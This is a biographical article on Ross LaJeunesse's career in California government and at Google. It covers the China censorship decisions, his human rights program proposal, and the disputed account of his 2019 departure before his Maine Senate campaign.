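# Ross LaJeunesse: Career in California Government, at Google and in Maine Politics

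## Education and work in Washington and California, to 2008

Ross LaJeunesse is an American lawyer and Democratic political aide who worked for California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger. He then spent 11 years at Google, where he ran public policy for Asia-Pacific and later the company's international relations. He left in 2019. In January 2020, while running for the US Senate in Maine, he said Google had pushed him out for advocating a company-wide human rights program. Google denied this and attributed his departure to a reorganization.

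Before Google hired him in 2008, LaJeunesse worked mostly on the staffs of public officials: two senators, a utilities commissioner, the State Controller and the governor. In between, he spent several years as a company lawyer. He told the Bay Area Reporter, an LGBTQ newspaper in San Francisco, that in those years he had never thought of running for office himself. The most exact record of the period is the announcement Governor Schwarzenegger's office made when it hired him, which Jon Fleischman posted in full on his California politics site as *Governor Makes Senior Level Appointments*. It gives dates for every job from 2000 on. The evidence for the 1990s is largely short biographies and interviews from his Senate campaign, which agree more on the outline than on the details.

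### Dartmouth, the Senate and Harvard

LaJeunesse graduated from Biddeford High School in southern Maine and went to Dartmouth College, where he was an undergraduate in 1990. He graduated magna cum laude in Asian Studies and was a member of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa, according to Inter-American Dialogue's speaker biography, *Ross LaJeunesse*. He later earned a law degree with honors from Harvard Law School. He also studied advanced Arabic at the American University in Cairo, though the date is unclear.

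His first jobs in politics came between his two degrees. The Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, reported that he worked first in the office of George Mitchell, the Maine Democrat who was then Senate Majority Leader, and later in that of Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts. *A former Google executive moved back to Maine* (Bangor Daily News, 2019) also places both jobs before he entered Harvard. No source gives exact years. The Bay Area Reporter placed the jobs in the mid-1990s, but it also reported that he moved to San Francisco in 1998, shortly after finishing law school. Because a law degree takes three years, he probably started at Harvard in 1994 or 1995, and Mitchell left the Senate in January 1995. He therefore probably did most of his Senate work in the first half of the 1990s.

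His rank in those offices is harder to establish. In the announcement, Schwarzenegger's staff called him a "policy analyst and administrative assistant", while the Inter-American Dialogue biography describes him as an advisor to both senators. "Administrative assistant" almost certainly had its everyday meaning, since he was only a year or two out of college, though the Senate once used it as the title for a senator's chief of staff.

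According to his Inter-American Dialogue biography, LaJeunesse was Kennedy's lead advisor on national and community service and on "reinventing government". National and community service refers to programs that support people while they do a period of community work, such as AmeriCorps, which Congress created in 1993. "Reinventing government" was the Clinton administration's name for its effort to make federal agencies cheaper and simpler to deal with. "Lead advisor" is a generous phrase, and speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so the biography is better evidence of the subjects he handled than of his seniority.

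He also worked on LGBTQ equality legislation, and the Bay Area Reporter named two bills. The first was the Ryan White Act, which funds care for people with HIV and AIDS. Congress passed the original law in August 1990, when LaJeunesse was in or just out of college, so he presumably helped prepare its renewal, which Congress completed in 1996. The second was an early version of the Employment Non-Discrimination Act, which would have barred employers from discriminating on grounds of sexual orientation but never became law. Kennedy introduced the first Senate version in 1994, which fits the dates above.

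The official account of these years contains one outright error. Schwarzenegger's office wrote that LaJeunesse had begun his career with Mitchell and "the Committee on Health and Human Services", and didn't mention Kennedy. The Senate had no such committee; Health and Human Services is a federal department. Until January 1995, Kennedy chaired the Committee on Labor and Human Resources, which dealt with health, national service and discrimination at work. Most likely, someone in Sacramento garbled the committee's name, and the "committee" job was the job with Kennedy. The job title supports this, since the Bay Area Reporter describes him as a policy analyst on Kennedy's staff. Every other biography that covers the period also says he worked for Kennedy.

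### Company lawyer and state official

After Harvard, LaJeunesse went to California. He said his student loans were too large for him to take a lawyer's job in Maine, the Bangor Daily News reported. The Sun Journal says he started in California at a law firm. The governor's announcement doesn't mention a firm, but its list of his legal jobs begins in 2000, so either he worked at one between 1998 and 2000 or the newspaper was summarizing his legal career loosely.

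From 2000 to 2002 he was vice president and general counsel (chief lawyer) of Avasta, a private technology infrastructure company. From 2002 to 2003 he was an attorney at Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that supplies much of northern and central California.

In 2003 LaJeunesse moved from a utility to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission oversees the rates, reliability and safety of the state's private utilities and has authority over telecommunications, including broadband. The governor appoints all five of its members, as Community Networks' *California Assembly Member Moves to Strip CPUC Broadband Oversight, Undermine Affordability Efforts* explains. LaJeunesse became chief of staff to one of them, Susan Kennedy, a Democrat unrelated to the senator. He ran her office rather than the commission's, a distinction the Sun Journal blurred by calling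 her "California's public utilities commissioner".

Kennedy's main subjects on the commission included broadband, infrastructure investment and consistency in regulation, according to Lake County News' *Appointments made to California Health Benefit Exchange*. Her work on broadband lends some support to LaJeunesse's statement, in his Bay Area Reporter interview, that he worked on the first report about broadband access in California while at the commission. That report is the only work from his years in state government that he has linked to a particular post.

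He left Kennedy in June 2005 to become chief of staff and chief deputy controller to Steve Westly, the elected State Controller and a Democrat. The Controller is the state's chief fiscal officer. The official job description, reprinted in the California Voter Foundation's *California Online Voter Guide* (2006), covers keeping the accounts of all public funds, running the state payroll, auditing state operations and sitting on numerous boards, including the Board of Equalization, which dealt with taxes. The office also sends out the state's payments, from income tax refunds to pensions. According to the State of California's *0840 State Controller* (2010), it takes in unclaimed property from banks and other businesses and returns it to the owners.

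For LaJeunesse's first year as his chief of staff, Westly was seeking the Democratic nomination to run against Governor Schwarzenegger. Jude Barry managed the campaign. Westly lost the primary in June 2006, and he had not run for a second term as Controller, so LaJeunesse would need a new job by January 2007.

### The Governor's office

LaJeunesse went to work for Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican whom Westly had hoped to unseat. Schwarzenegger's defeat in a special election a year earlier had made this possible. He had called the 2005 election on four measures, on teacher tenure, union dues, state spending and the drawing of electoral districts, and on November 8 voters rejected all of them. Sactown Magazine's *Between the Lines* reports that almost everyone had warned him against calling the vote, especially his wife, Maria Shriver. Afterwards she asked the Republican strategist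 Stu Spencer, who had run Ronald Reagan's campaigns, how to rescue her husband's career. Spencer reportedly told her that he should govern, hold no more special elections and find a way to work with the Democratic-majority Legislature.

Before the end of the month Schwarzenegger had chosen Susan Kennedy as his chief of staff. CBS News' *Arnold Names Dem. Chief Of Staff* reported that the appointment surprised both parties, because Kennedy had been cabinet secretary to Gray Davis, the Democratic governor whom Schwarzenegger replaced in the 2003 recall. She was to run the staff from day to day and help carry out the governor's policies. One member of the state Republican Party's board resigned over her appointment. In the following days Schwarzenegger moved a liberal aide, Terry Tamminen, to a lesser post and promoted two Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Demotes Deputy, Puts 2 Republicans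 in Key Roles* interpreted these changes as an attempt to reassure conservatives.

The governor's inner circle already included several Democrats when Kennedy joined, according to The Advocate (2005). Among them was Daniel Zingale, another former Davis aide, who was Shriver's chief of staff. By the time LaJeunesse arrived, the administration regularly hired Democrats, though the governor's party still resented it.

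Susan Kennedy, Zingale and Shriver, all Democrats, recruited LaJeunesse late in 2006, according to Capitol Weekly's *Major changes afoot in Schwarzenegger administration*, which relied on several unnamed people who knew the governor's staff. Kennedy's part is easy to understand, since LaJeunesse had run her office for two years. Zingale had pushed for Kennedy's appointment, Capitol Weekly reported elsewhere, and was an old friend of Westly's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Advisor Named to Lead Shriver's Staff*. Shriver was Senator Kennedy's niece. Whether the connections to Westly and Senator Kennedy played any part in LaJeunesse's recruitment is a guess, since his employment record confirms only his working relationship with Susan Kennedy.

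The announcement covered ten people, seven Republicans and three Democrats. LaJeunesse became deputy chief of staff and senior advisor to the governor, at a salary of $123,252. The post did not need the state Senate's approval. He was the only Democrat among the four deputy chiefs of staff on the list. Unlike his title, those of the other three indicated their responsibilities. Cynthia Bryant was in charge of the planning and research office, Dan Dunmoyer of the cabinet, and Chris Kahn of relations with the Legislature.

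LaJeunesse was most probably appointed in December 2006. Schwarzenegger won re-election on November 7 and began his second term on January 5, 2007. When Capitol Weekly wrote about the staff changes after the election, the hiring was still only "likely" and LaJeunesse's title uncertain. In the announcement, the governor spoke of beginning a new year and a second term, which would fit late December or early January. The same list of appointments included Kahn, a new hire from a lobbying firm, and Michael Prosio. On December 18 Schwarzenegger sent the Speaker a letter, printed in the Assembly's journal (California State Assembly, 2006), naming both men as members of his staff who could sign for bills that had passed the Legislature. Margaret Fortune was also on the list, and Our Weekly's *Margaret Fortune appointed* (2008) dates her time as senior advisor from 2006. The announcement could still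 have come in the first days of January, after some of the staff had started work.

Schwarzenegger named four subjects for the year ahead: health care reform, protecting the environment, making schools more accountable to children and parents, and prison overcrowding. The first attack on the new team was over health care. In Consumer Watchdog's *Schwarzenegger Personnel Moves Indicate Deeper Influence of Insurance, Big Business Interests*, a press release issued on the day of the announcement, the campaigner Douglas Heller objected that Kahn's old firm represented health insurers and that Dunmoyer had led an insurance lobby, but he did not criticize LaJeunesse.

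Little is documented about LaJeunesse's own work in the Governor's office. He told the Sun Journal in 2019 that his time in government had given him experience in bringing high-speed internet to rural areas and in combating gang violence. The broadband work began at the utilities commission and may have continued under Schwarzenegger. The gang work may well date from the Governor's office, since it fits better there than with a utilities regulator or the state's accountant, but he did not say so, and it was not among the four subjects on the governor's list. His senior title is not enough to credit him with a share in the health care or prison plans, which others worked on.

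When he entered the Senate race, LaJeunesse told News Center Maine that working as a Democrat in a Republican administration was one of the experiences that showed him how to talk with people who disagreed with him. That lesson is obviously useful to a candidate, and he gave no example of it from Sacramento.

During these years he kept his home in San Francisco and commuted to the capital on most weekdays. The Bay Area Reporter wrote that he did this for four years while working for the Controller and the governor, which is slightly too long. The period from June 2005 to his departure for Google in 2008 was at most three and a half years, and he worked for Schwarzenegger for at most a little over two of them.

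## Google policy work in Asia and worldwide, 2008 to 2017

LaJeunesse joined Google in 2008, but it is unclear what he did at the company before 2010. Accounts of his time there, such as MediaPost's *Former Google Head of International Relations Questions Business Deals*, start with his work on China. In January 2010 Google sent him to Hong Kong as its first head of policy in Asia. Its leaders had announced that month that they would stop censoring search results in China, and he spent much of the year dealing with the consequences.

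### The censored search service

Google had offered a Chinese-language version of Google.com since 2000, from servers outside China. The company did not censor it, but the Chinese authorities did. They blocked Google News and Google's stored copies of web pages, and filtered searches for banned keywords, according to the OpenNet Initiative, a research group that studied internet filtering. On January 25, 2006, Google launched a second service, Google.cn, which ran inside China and left out results that Chinese law prohibited.

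Two days later, Andrew McLaughlin (2006), the company's senior policy counsel, wrote in *Google in China* that Google.com appeared to be down about 10% of the time in China and was slow when it worked. In a passage quoted by the technology blogger John Gruber (2006), McLaughlin conceded that filtering compromised Google's mission but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population compromised it far more. Gruber welcomed the plain speaking on that point but accused McLaughlin of dissembling, because the post made official blocking sound like a technical fault.

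Google explained the decision more frankly three weeks after the launch, when Elliot Schrage, who ran its communications and public affairs, testified to Congress. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) said that all traffic to Google's foreign servers had to pass through one of China's international gateways, where network operators filtered it heavily. Only servers inside the country would avoid the gateways, but Google needed a license to put them there, and the license obliged it to remove links to illegal content. Schrage acknowledged the argument that Google should stay out because it should never take part in censorship, but he expected its market share to shrink toward zero if it stayed out. Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, had grown from 2.5% of the market in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google had fallen below 30%.

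Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches. Google would tell users when it had removed results and would keep the uncensored Google.com available. It would not host Gmail or its blogging service in China, because a government may have legal power over data stored in its territory. He acknowledged that Google also wanted the business and argued that the plan was consistent with "Don't be evil", the company's early motto.

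The 2% estimate was a weak part of this case because it counted all searches equally, though some matter far more to a censor than others. At the hearing, according to the U.S. House of Representatives record, Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey described searching for "Tiananmen Square" on both Google.com and Google.cn. Google.com returned pictures of the violence against protesters there, and the results on Google.cn were entirely different. Schrage told the committee it was too early to be proud of the decision, and promised that Google would reconsider if it could not meet its aims in China.

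### The decision to stop censoring

For nearly four years Google complied with the Chinese government's growing demands to remove search results, according to a Washington Post report on LaJeunesse that the NZ Herald reprinted. In mid-December 2009, the company detected an attack from China on its systems. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, disclosed the attack on January 12, 2010, in *A new approach to China*. The attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and targeted at least twenty other large companies.

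Drummond believed one of the attackers' main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, and to have seen subject lines and account details but not the content of emails. Separately, the investigation found that outsiders had routinely entered the accounts of dozens of Gmail users in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China, most likely by tricking them into revealing their passwords or planting malicious software on their computers.

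Google had justified Google.cn by arguing that its presence would help open up the Chinese internet. Drummond cited the attacks, the surveillance and a year of tightening limits on online speech as reasons to review that judgment, and he quoted the 2006 promise to reconsider. He said Google would no longer censor Google.cn and would ask the government over the next few weeks whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine in China. He accepted that Google might have to close the site and possibly its Chinese offices.

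In an update on March 22, Google reported that Chinese officials had insisted throughout the talks that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. That day the company stopped censoring search results and began redirecting visitors from Google.cn to its Hong Kong site, where mainland censorship rules did not apply. The site offered them search in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. Google planned to keep its research staff in China and a sales team whose size would depend on whether mainland users could reach the Hong Kong site.

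The redirect lasted about three months. Google had stopped censoring its own search results, but it made a concession when Beijing threatened to revoke its license to operate on the mainland. On June 29 the company said it would stop sending users to Hong Kong automatically (McDonald and Liedtke, 2010, *Google scrambles to save Internet license in China*). China renewed the license in July, and its government said Google had pledged not to provide "lawbreaking content" (Tran, 2010).

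### LaJeunesse in Hong Kong

Google's leaders made the decision, and LaJeunesse had to carry it out. Drummond wrote that executives in the United States had driven it, and co-founder Sergey Brin defended it publicly that year. The Post reported that LaJeunesse traveled to Beijing every week for months and negotiated directly with the Chinese government.

LaJeunesse told the newspaper that he had worried about the safety of Google's employees in China. He stressed this on a call with Drummond and Kent Walker, another senior Google lawyer and LaJeunesse's mentor. Drummond replied heatedly that he didn't need reminding. Walker phoned LaJeunesse that evening to reassure him that he was doing the right thing, which LaJeunesse remembered as one of the kindest things anyone did for him at the company.

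Drummond did not comment to the Post, so LaJeunesse is the only source for the story. Drummond's two announcements show that he had thought about the staff, so the two men may well have agreed on the point they were arguing about. In the first he wrote that employees in China had neither known of the move nor taken part in it, and in the second that nobody should hold them responsible.

William Fitzgerald, who worked for LaJeunesse in Hong Kong, told the Post that Google's leaders relied on LaJeunesse for two and a half years in their dealings with China, the "most fraught relationship" in the company's history. Fitzgerald saw the work firsthand, but he was not a neutral witness, since he had worked under LaJeunesse and had left Google in 2018 and started a campaign advisory firm. His statement is good evidence that LaJeunesse was central to the talks, though it does not show how much he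 influenced their outcome.

The University of Hong Kong's *Keeping the Internet Open* (2010), the notice for a talk LaJeunesse gave on September 29, 2010, lists his title as Head of Public Policy and Government Affairs for Asia. He oversaw relations with governments throughout the Asia-Pacific region, not only China, and advised Google on data security, privacy and free speech. Some of this work was elementary. He later told Brian Pellot of Religion News Service that a Southeast Asian ambassador had closed the door and asked him what the internet was and why he needed to care about it.

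### Proposals to return to China

Within a year, LaJeunesse said, Google's Maps team approached him about launching in China. Other plans to re-enter the market followed, seemingly every year. According to the Post, the main motive was fear of losing control of Android, Google's mobile operating system.

Android is open source, so phone makers can use the basic software without Google's permission. Google exerts control through its app store and through an official version of Android whose terms require manufacturers to put apps such as Google Search on the home screen. Google could not offer either in China without accepting the government's demands for censorship and access to user data. Chinese manufacturers could therefore build Android phones while Google had little control over what was installed on them.

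One proposal, Project Sidewinder, was for an Android app store in China. The Post named it as an example of the plans in which LaJeunesse "interceded" because they raised concerns, but did not report what he argued or what became of the project. He was plainly in a position to object, though it is uncertain whether his objections decided the outcome.

In October 2013, LaJeunesse used Vietnam as an example of another restrictive market when he spoke in Bali at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations conference. According to the rough transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights Online* (2013), he said Google expected many demands from Vietnam's government to block information or provide user data. He asked why the company should enter, since it would refuse those demands, but he also cited its mission of reaching as many users as possible. Schrage had weighed much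 the same considerations in 2006 and favored entry, while LaJeunesse left the question open.

### The move to a global post

By the time of the Bali conference, LaJeunesse was Google's global head of free expression and international relations. "Free expression" was the company's name for its policy work on censorship and government demands to remove content. He probably took the post in 2012, the date given in The Western Journal's *Google's Former Head of Int'l Relations Blasts Company's Treatment of Minorities, Women*. That article is a partisan outlet's account of his 2020 essay and would be weak evidence alone, but Fitzgerald's two and a half years, counted from January 2010, also end in the middle of 2012. He still had that title in early 2014. By the time he left Google, he was working in Washington and his title, according to the Post, was global head of international relations.

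In Bali he described how his team tried to influence governments. He said it could be counterproductive for Google to demand open internet access, so the company funded local nonprofit groups that would be more persuasive. In Southeast Asia, where governments were concentrating on economic growth, Google argued directly that growth depended on the free flow of information. He wanted carmakers and other ordinary businesses to make the same argument, because they too relied on the internet.

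He also wanted trade agreements to protect the movement of data across borders, extending Schrage's 2006 suggestion that governments treat censorship as a trade barrier. He particularly opposed data localization laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. Google was then discussing such rules with Indonesia and Brazil. LaJeunesse said many governments proposed them because they didn't understand how the internet worked. Google, he said, might split a single email into pieces and store them in data centers around the world. He argued that a small country that insisted on localization risked cutting itself off, though companies would find it much harder to leave Brazil.

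The technical point was sound, but it didn't fully answer the governments, because the underlying disagreement was over whether they should have access to the data. They wanted data on their territory so that they would have jurisdiction over it, and Google had kept Gmail's servers out of China to prevent that. LaJeunesse himself saw it as an advantage that spreading data around kept it out of various jurisdictions.

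An Indian lawyer in the audience challenged LaJeunesse, saying that when people in India sued over online content, companies such as Google argued that the American parent ran the service and the Indian subsidiary was not responsible. LaJeunesse denied that Google was hiding behind this arrangement. He said Indian law gave too little protection to intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's speech, and that accepting full liability there would be "highly problematic". He said Google was fighting the cases in court while lobbying to change the rules and supporting Indian campaign groups.

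### The rules he defended

LaJeunesse gave his fullest account of Google's approach to removing content in his interview with Pellot in early 2014. Twenty countries had asked the company to take down material because it caused religious offense. Where a valid law banned such material, as in India, he said Google usually had to comply. It first checked that a request met the letter and spirit of the law, and often pushed to narrow it. Google might then restrict a video on its Indian site but leave it up on Google.com.

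This was close to the policy Schrage had described eight years earlier, when Google also applied it to China. Chinese censorship was a legal requirement too, so obeying valid local law cannot by itself explain why Google accepted removals in India but refused them on Google.cn. The cases differed in how much the government demanded and what else it did, both of which are matters of judgment.

LaJeunesse called Search "sacrosanct" and said Google would remove results only when the law absolutely required it. Because YouTube and the social network Google+ were communities as well as platforms, he said, the company set rules for them that went beyond the law, including a ban on hate speech. Even there he preferred counter-speech, or answering hateful speech with better speech. He said censorship only hid the hatred, and he would rather know where it came from. Google had trained 150 community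 organizers to use YouTube against extremist messages. It had also worked with the Holocaust Museum on distinguishing hateful speech from speech likely to incite violence.

LaJeunesse defended Google+'s compromise on anonymity, which favored real names but allowed established pseudonyms. He gave the example of Syrians who could not safely identify themselves when posting about chemical attacks.

Google departed from these rules in 2012, when it blocked the anti-Islam video "Innocence of Muslims" in Egypt and Libya amid violent protests, although the video did not break YouTube's guidelines. LaJeunesse took part in the discussions and said the decision came from the highest level of the company. Google restored access with a warning once the situation had calmed. It refused to block the video in Pakistan, and the government there blocked all of YouTube, which was still unavailable when LaJeunesse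 spoke to Pellot. LaJeunesse said the company tried to do the right thing in such cases, but it was not always clear what that was.

His global team grew to 23 people. The Post reported that its work included election safety in Latin America and contests with Russia and China over the future of the internet. The team also built relationships with civil society groups, many of them fierce critics of Google. Some team members worked specifically on human rights, and in 2017 LaJeunesse began pressing Google on the subject.

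## The human rights proposal and his departure, 2017 to 2020

For about two years LaJeunesse asked Google to set up a formal human rights program. Google did not adopt his proposal, and in 2019 it eliminated his job. The most detailed account is the Washington Post's *A top Google exec pushed the company to commit to human rights* (Tiku, 2020). Tiku interviewed LaJeunesse, and the Post saw emails and documents from the period. Much of the other coverage relied on his own public statement.

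### What alarmed him in 2017

Project Dragonfly was Google's plan for a search app that would comply with Chinese censorship. Internal documents described a blacklist of sensitive queries that would return no results, according to The Intercept's *Google Censorship Plan Is “Not Right” and “Stupid”*. The app would also have linked a user's searches to their phone number. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the plan before The Intercept exposed it in August 2018.

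LaJeunesse told the Post that he had heard about Dragonfly before it had a code name. In 2017 he saw it moving forward, even though he had warned that the Chinese government would expect access to user data. He was also alarmed at being excluded from decisions, according to The Verge's *Former Google human rights chief says he was ‘sidelined’*, and Google eventually brought in a colleague to oversee the project's policy issues. He concluded that executives were determined to enter China. Google described the project as an experiment. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2018 that the company had wanted to learn what search in China would look like, but also stressed the market's importance.

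Lokman Tsui, Google's head of free expression for Asia and the Pacific from 2011 to 2014, shared the concern about user data. He told The Intercept that the authorities could seize data held in China, and that a phone app might collect location and call records as well as searches. Google had kept Gmail's servers out of China in 2006 because of the same risk of seizure. Tsui supported LaJeunesse's view of the risk, but he had left Google years earlier and was commenting on leaked documents, so he could not confirm what LaJeunesse told executives in 2017.

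In December 2017 Google launched an AI center in Beijing for academic research. LaJeunesse objected because, in his experience, there was no distinction in China between government, industry and academia. If he was right, the Chinese government might obtain research that Google did with Chinese academics. The Post did not report any case of this happening at the center.

His other two concerns were about Google's cloud-computing division. It was working on Project Maven, a contract to supply the Pentagon with computer vision for drones, and LaJeunesse said it was also pursuing cloud deals with the Saudi government. In 2021, after he had left, Google went ahead with plans for a data center in Saudi Arabia, and employees and human rights advocates criticized the decision, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC*.

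LaJeunesse first made his proposal six months before the Beijing center opened, so the center cannot have prompted it. He told the Post he made it because Google was expanding quickly into risky businesses and countries with weak rule of law, its co-founders seemed more distant, and new people were making the decisions. He could no longer be sure that he or his deputies would be present, or that anyone would take their advice. ITPro's *Former Google exec rails against firm over human rights policies* also reported that he blamed the push into China on the change of leadership. Proposals to return to China were not new, so he was describing a change in how willing Google's leaders were to proceed.

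### The proposed program

LaJeunesse modeled the program on how Google handled privacy and security. While he was in Asia, the company faced a scandal because its Street View mapping project had collected data from Wi-Fi networks. Google responded by training employees in privacy principles and giving a director of privacy a more senior role. LaJeunesse wanted a similar system for human rights, with staff in areas such as supply chain, policy, and ethics and compliance who would coordinate risk assessments across the company.

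The program would have reviewed new products during development and assessed the human rights impact of every major product launch and market entry, according to *Human rights expert says Google pushed him out after China criticism* (Ingram, 2020). Dragonfly would have needed an assessment both as a major product launch and as an entry into a new market.

He also wanted Google to commit publicly to established legal standards, which Silicon Republic's *Google exec claims he was pushed out for raising human rights concerns* (2020) identified as the United Nations' declaration of human rights. The declaration is not a treaty, but later treaties made its principles binding on governments. Companies can adopt those principles voluntarily, as LaJeunesse was asking Google to do.

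### Kent Walker's objections

In June 2017, LaJeunesse took the idea to Kent Walker, his mentor and by then Google's chief lawyer and head of policy. He pointed out that companies such as Yahoo had set up human rights programs only after a disaster, and said Google had a chance to lead. It could also publicize work it was already doing, such as its role as a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, a body of companies, nonprofits and academics that reviews how its members handle free expression and privacy.

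LaJeunesse told the Post that Walker's expression was enough to make him scale back the plan. He began to call it a "narrative" around human rights, but he kept the public commitment, which he considered vital. He expected the commitment to help his team join discussions about projects such as Dragonfly, where they could remind executives what Google had promised and warn them of the criticism it would face for breaking that promise.

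After LaJeunesse sent his first official memo, Walker replied that product teams should handle human rights. In an email to several executives that June, he wrote that taking each issue on its merits would feel "more grounded and authentic" and would suit Pichai's focus on products. This was a reasonable argument about management, since the people building a product usually understand it best, but it didn't address LaJeunesse's main worry that a team eager to launch might not ask for advice or might ignore it.

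Walker also worried that a formal commitment could increase Google's legal liability. According to Silicon Republic, LaJeunesse said his side obtained an opinion from outside experts who considered this fear unfounded, but the article did not name the experts or explain their reasoning. LaJeunesse wanted a promise that people could hold Google to, and a company's chief lawyer has good reason to be wary of one.

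According to LaJeunesse, Walker raised new questions about the proposal for two years but never vetoed it, and the discussion eventually narrowed to which of Google's corporate blogs should carry a statement. LaJeunesse compared the process to quicksand. When Maven and Dragonfly became public controversies in 2018, he reframed the plan in terms he thought senior executives would accept. He also sent his deputies to meetings about a planned AI ethics council, hoping the advice would be better received if it did not come from him.

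### Google's alternative: the AI Principles

Google told the Post that it already carried out human rights impact assessments across its products and services, and that its AI Principles guided its decisions. After employees protested Maven, Google chose not to renew the contract and, in June 2018, published the principles. One of them ruled out AI whose purpose violated "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

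Brett Solomon of Access Now, a group that campaigns for an open internet, objected to this approach in the same report. He said ethics were subjective and depended on the company, while the effects of its decisions fell on people such as Uighurs in China and protesters in Hong Kong. His argument is strong because a company can rewrite its own ethics principles but not international human rights standards. He overstated the contrast in Google's case, because the 2018 principles did refer to human rights law. But Google decided what that reference required, and the principles applied only to AI, so they weren't a general check on whether Google should enter a country or censor its search results there.

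Some evidence supports Google's claim about assessments. Google's cloud division asked Business for Social Responsibility, an outside organization, to assess the human rights effects of a celebrity recognition tool before launching it in October 2019. Google said in a 2020 post, *Respecting rights*, that the assessment had strengthened its practices. This was a careful assessment of one sensitive product, but it was published after LaJeunesse had left and does not establish that Google assessed every major launch as he had proposed.

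In Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, a 2020 filing, a group of shareholders argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had neither comprehensive human rights policies nor adequate board oversight. More than 80 institutional investors had asked for talks on the subject in November 2019, but according to the filing, the company refused. The shareholders were campaigning for a new board committee, so they had reason to stress the gaps. Ranking Digital Rights, which compares technology companies' policies, also found in its 2020 index that Google disclosed less about its human rights oversight than other companies in the Global Network Initiative. The index measured what companies disclosed, so Google may have done more in private.

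### Two accounts of his exit

In February 2019 Google told LaJeunesse that it was eliminating his role in a reorganization of its Washington office. The reorganization also shifted the focus of two members of his team who worked on human rights. Google offered him a job as "foreign policy institutions leader", which he considered a demotion to something like a glorified lobbyist. Ingram reported that LaJeunesse said Google made the offer after he had hired a lawyer and that it wanted his "acquiescence and silence" in exchange. He turned it down and left without signing a nondisclosure agreement so he could speak freely.

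Google spokeswoman Jenn Kaiser said the company had offered LaJeunesse a new position "at the exact same level and compensation". Google said that his old role did not fit its new structure, which divided policy work by region and product, and that the changes had nothing to do with individual performance. In a fuller version of the statement, published in City AM's *‘Don’t be evil’*, Google added that the reorganization had affected many members of the policy team and did not change its commitment to human rights.

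The two descriptions of the job offer are compatible because Google was describing its grade and pay, while LaJeunesse was describing its responsibilities. He had been leading a global team, so he could have kept his salary and still lost most of his influence. Business Insider was technically right that he left voluntarily, but he left because Google was eliminating his job and he did not want the replacement. He and Google mainly disagree about why it eliminated his role.

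LaJeunesse believed his advocacy on diversity had also made him a target. He belonged to the policy team's Diversity & Inclusion Council. He told The Verge that his boss had suggested at a staff meeting that Asian employees "don't like to ask questions". He also described a diversity exercise in which employees sorted themselves by identity and wrote down stereotypes. LaJeunesse, who is gay, joined a group labeled "homos" and had stereotypes shouted at him. He stopped the exercise in his room and complained to human resources. Someone in that department then accidentally copied him into an email that criticized him for raising these issues and suggested a colleague "do some digging" on him.

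That email would be the most direct evidence of hostility toward him, but no outlet reported seeing it. The Post saw emails and documents about the human rights proposal but did not say whether the email was among them. Google's reply, as The Verge reported it, did not address the email.

The sources also disagree about when he left. The Post and The Verge, which both interviewed him, give April 2019, while The Washington Times (2020) gives May. April is more likely, since the Post also placed his departure three months before a mid-July Senate hearing on Google. He may have stopped work in April and left the payroll in May, but none of the reports says so.

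### How strong is his case?

LaJeunesse's account of the proposal is well supported. Walker's email shows that Walker was resisting a separate program in June 2017, long before LaJeunesse became a candidate. Walker declined to comment, and Google's published replies did not dispute that LaJeunesse made the proposal or that the company did not adopt it. Kaiser confirmed that Google had no equivalent of the human rights directors at Facebook and Twitter, and said it relied on cooperation between teams.

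His claim about Google's motive is much weaker. None of the documents that the Post described links his advocacy to the loss of his job. Fitzgerald, his former colleague in Hong Kong, had left Google before the reorganization and could not say why it happened. David Kaye, the United Nations expert on freedom of expression, told the Post that people like LaJeunesse needed support from senior leaders. Kaye knew him through human rights work and had no inside knowledge of the decision.

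LaJeunesse said that 98% of respondents had approved of him as a manager in his latest review, and that he had belonged to a selective program for Google's top talent since 2012. Both would count against poor performance as the reason for his departure, but Google never gave that reason. The timing doesn't show why he left either. Google told him about his role some 20 months after he first pitched the proposal, but he had kept pressing it in the meantime.

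His candidacy is a reason to treat his allegations with caution. He made them public on January 2, 2020, about two months after he entered the Senate race, and a break with Google over principle was useful to his campaign. Google alluded to this when it wished him well with his "political ambitions". But he had refused to sign the nondisclosure agreement months before he announced his candidacy. That suggests he already wanted to be able to criticize the company, though he may have been considering a campaign by then.

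The evidence is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it. Google could also have reorganized the team for ordinary reasons and decided it no longer needed a senior executive with LaJeunesse's responsibilities. Such a decision would still support his complaint that human rights had become less important to the company.

Google had dropped Dragonfly by the time LaJeunesse spoke publicly. In March 2019, the month after it told him about his role, the company said no work was under way on the project. In July, Karan Bhatia, its vice president of public policy, told senators that Google had terminated it, Fortune (2019) reported. But Google did not rule out bringing search back to China.

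### What Google has changed since

Google now has a human rights program that includes much of what LaJeunesse asked for. Google's *Human Rights* describes it as a central function that advises product teams, manages impact assessments and checks that the whole company meets its commitments. In it, Google publicly commits to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties that implement it, and the United Nations' guiding principles for business.

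It is unclear when the program began. In its spring 2020 post, Google mentioned a "global human rights policy lead" but not a program. By December 2022 Google had a global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, who described the program's work in detail in *Our ongoing commitment to human rights* (Walden, 2022). She said its assessments informed Google's planning when it took cloud services into new countries. This is close to the review of new markets that LaJeunesse had wanted, though Google has not said that it assesses every major launch. There is also no evidence that his proposal led to the program. Investors were pressing for similar changes, and new European rules were making human rights checks a legal duty for companies.

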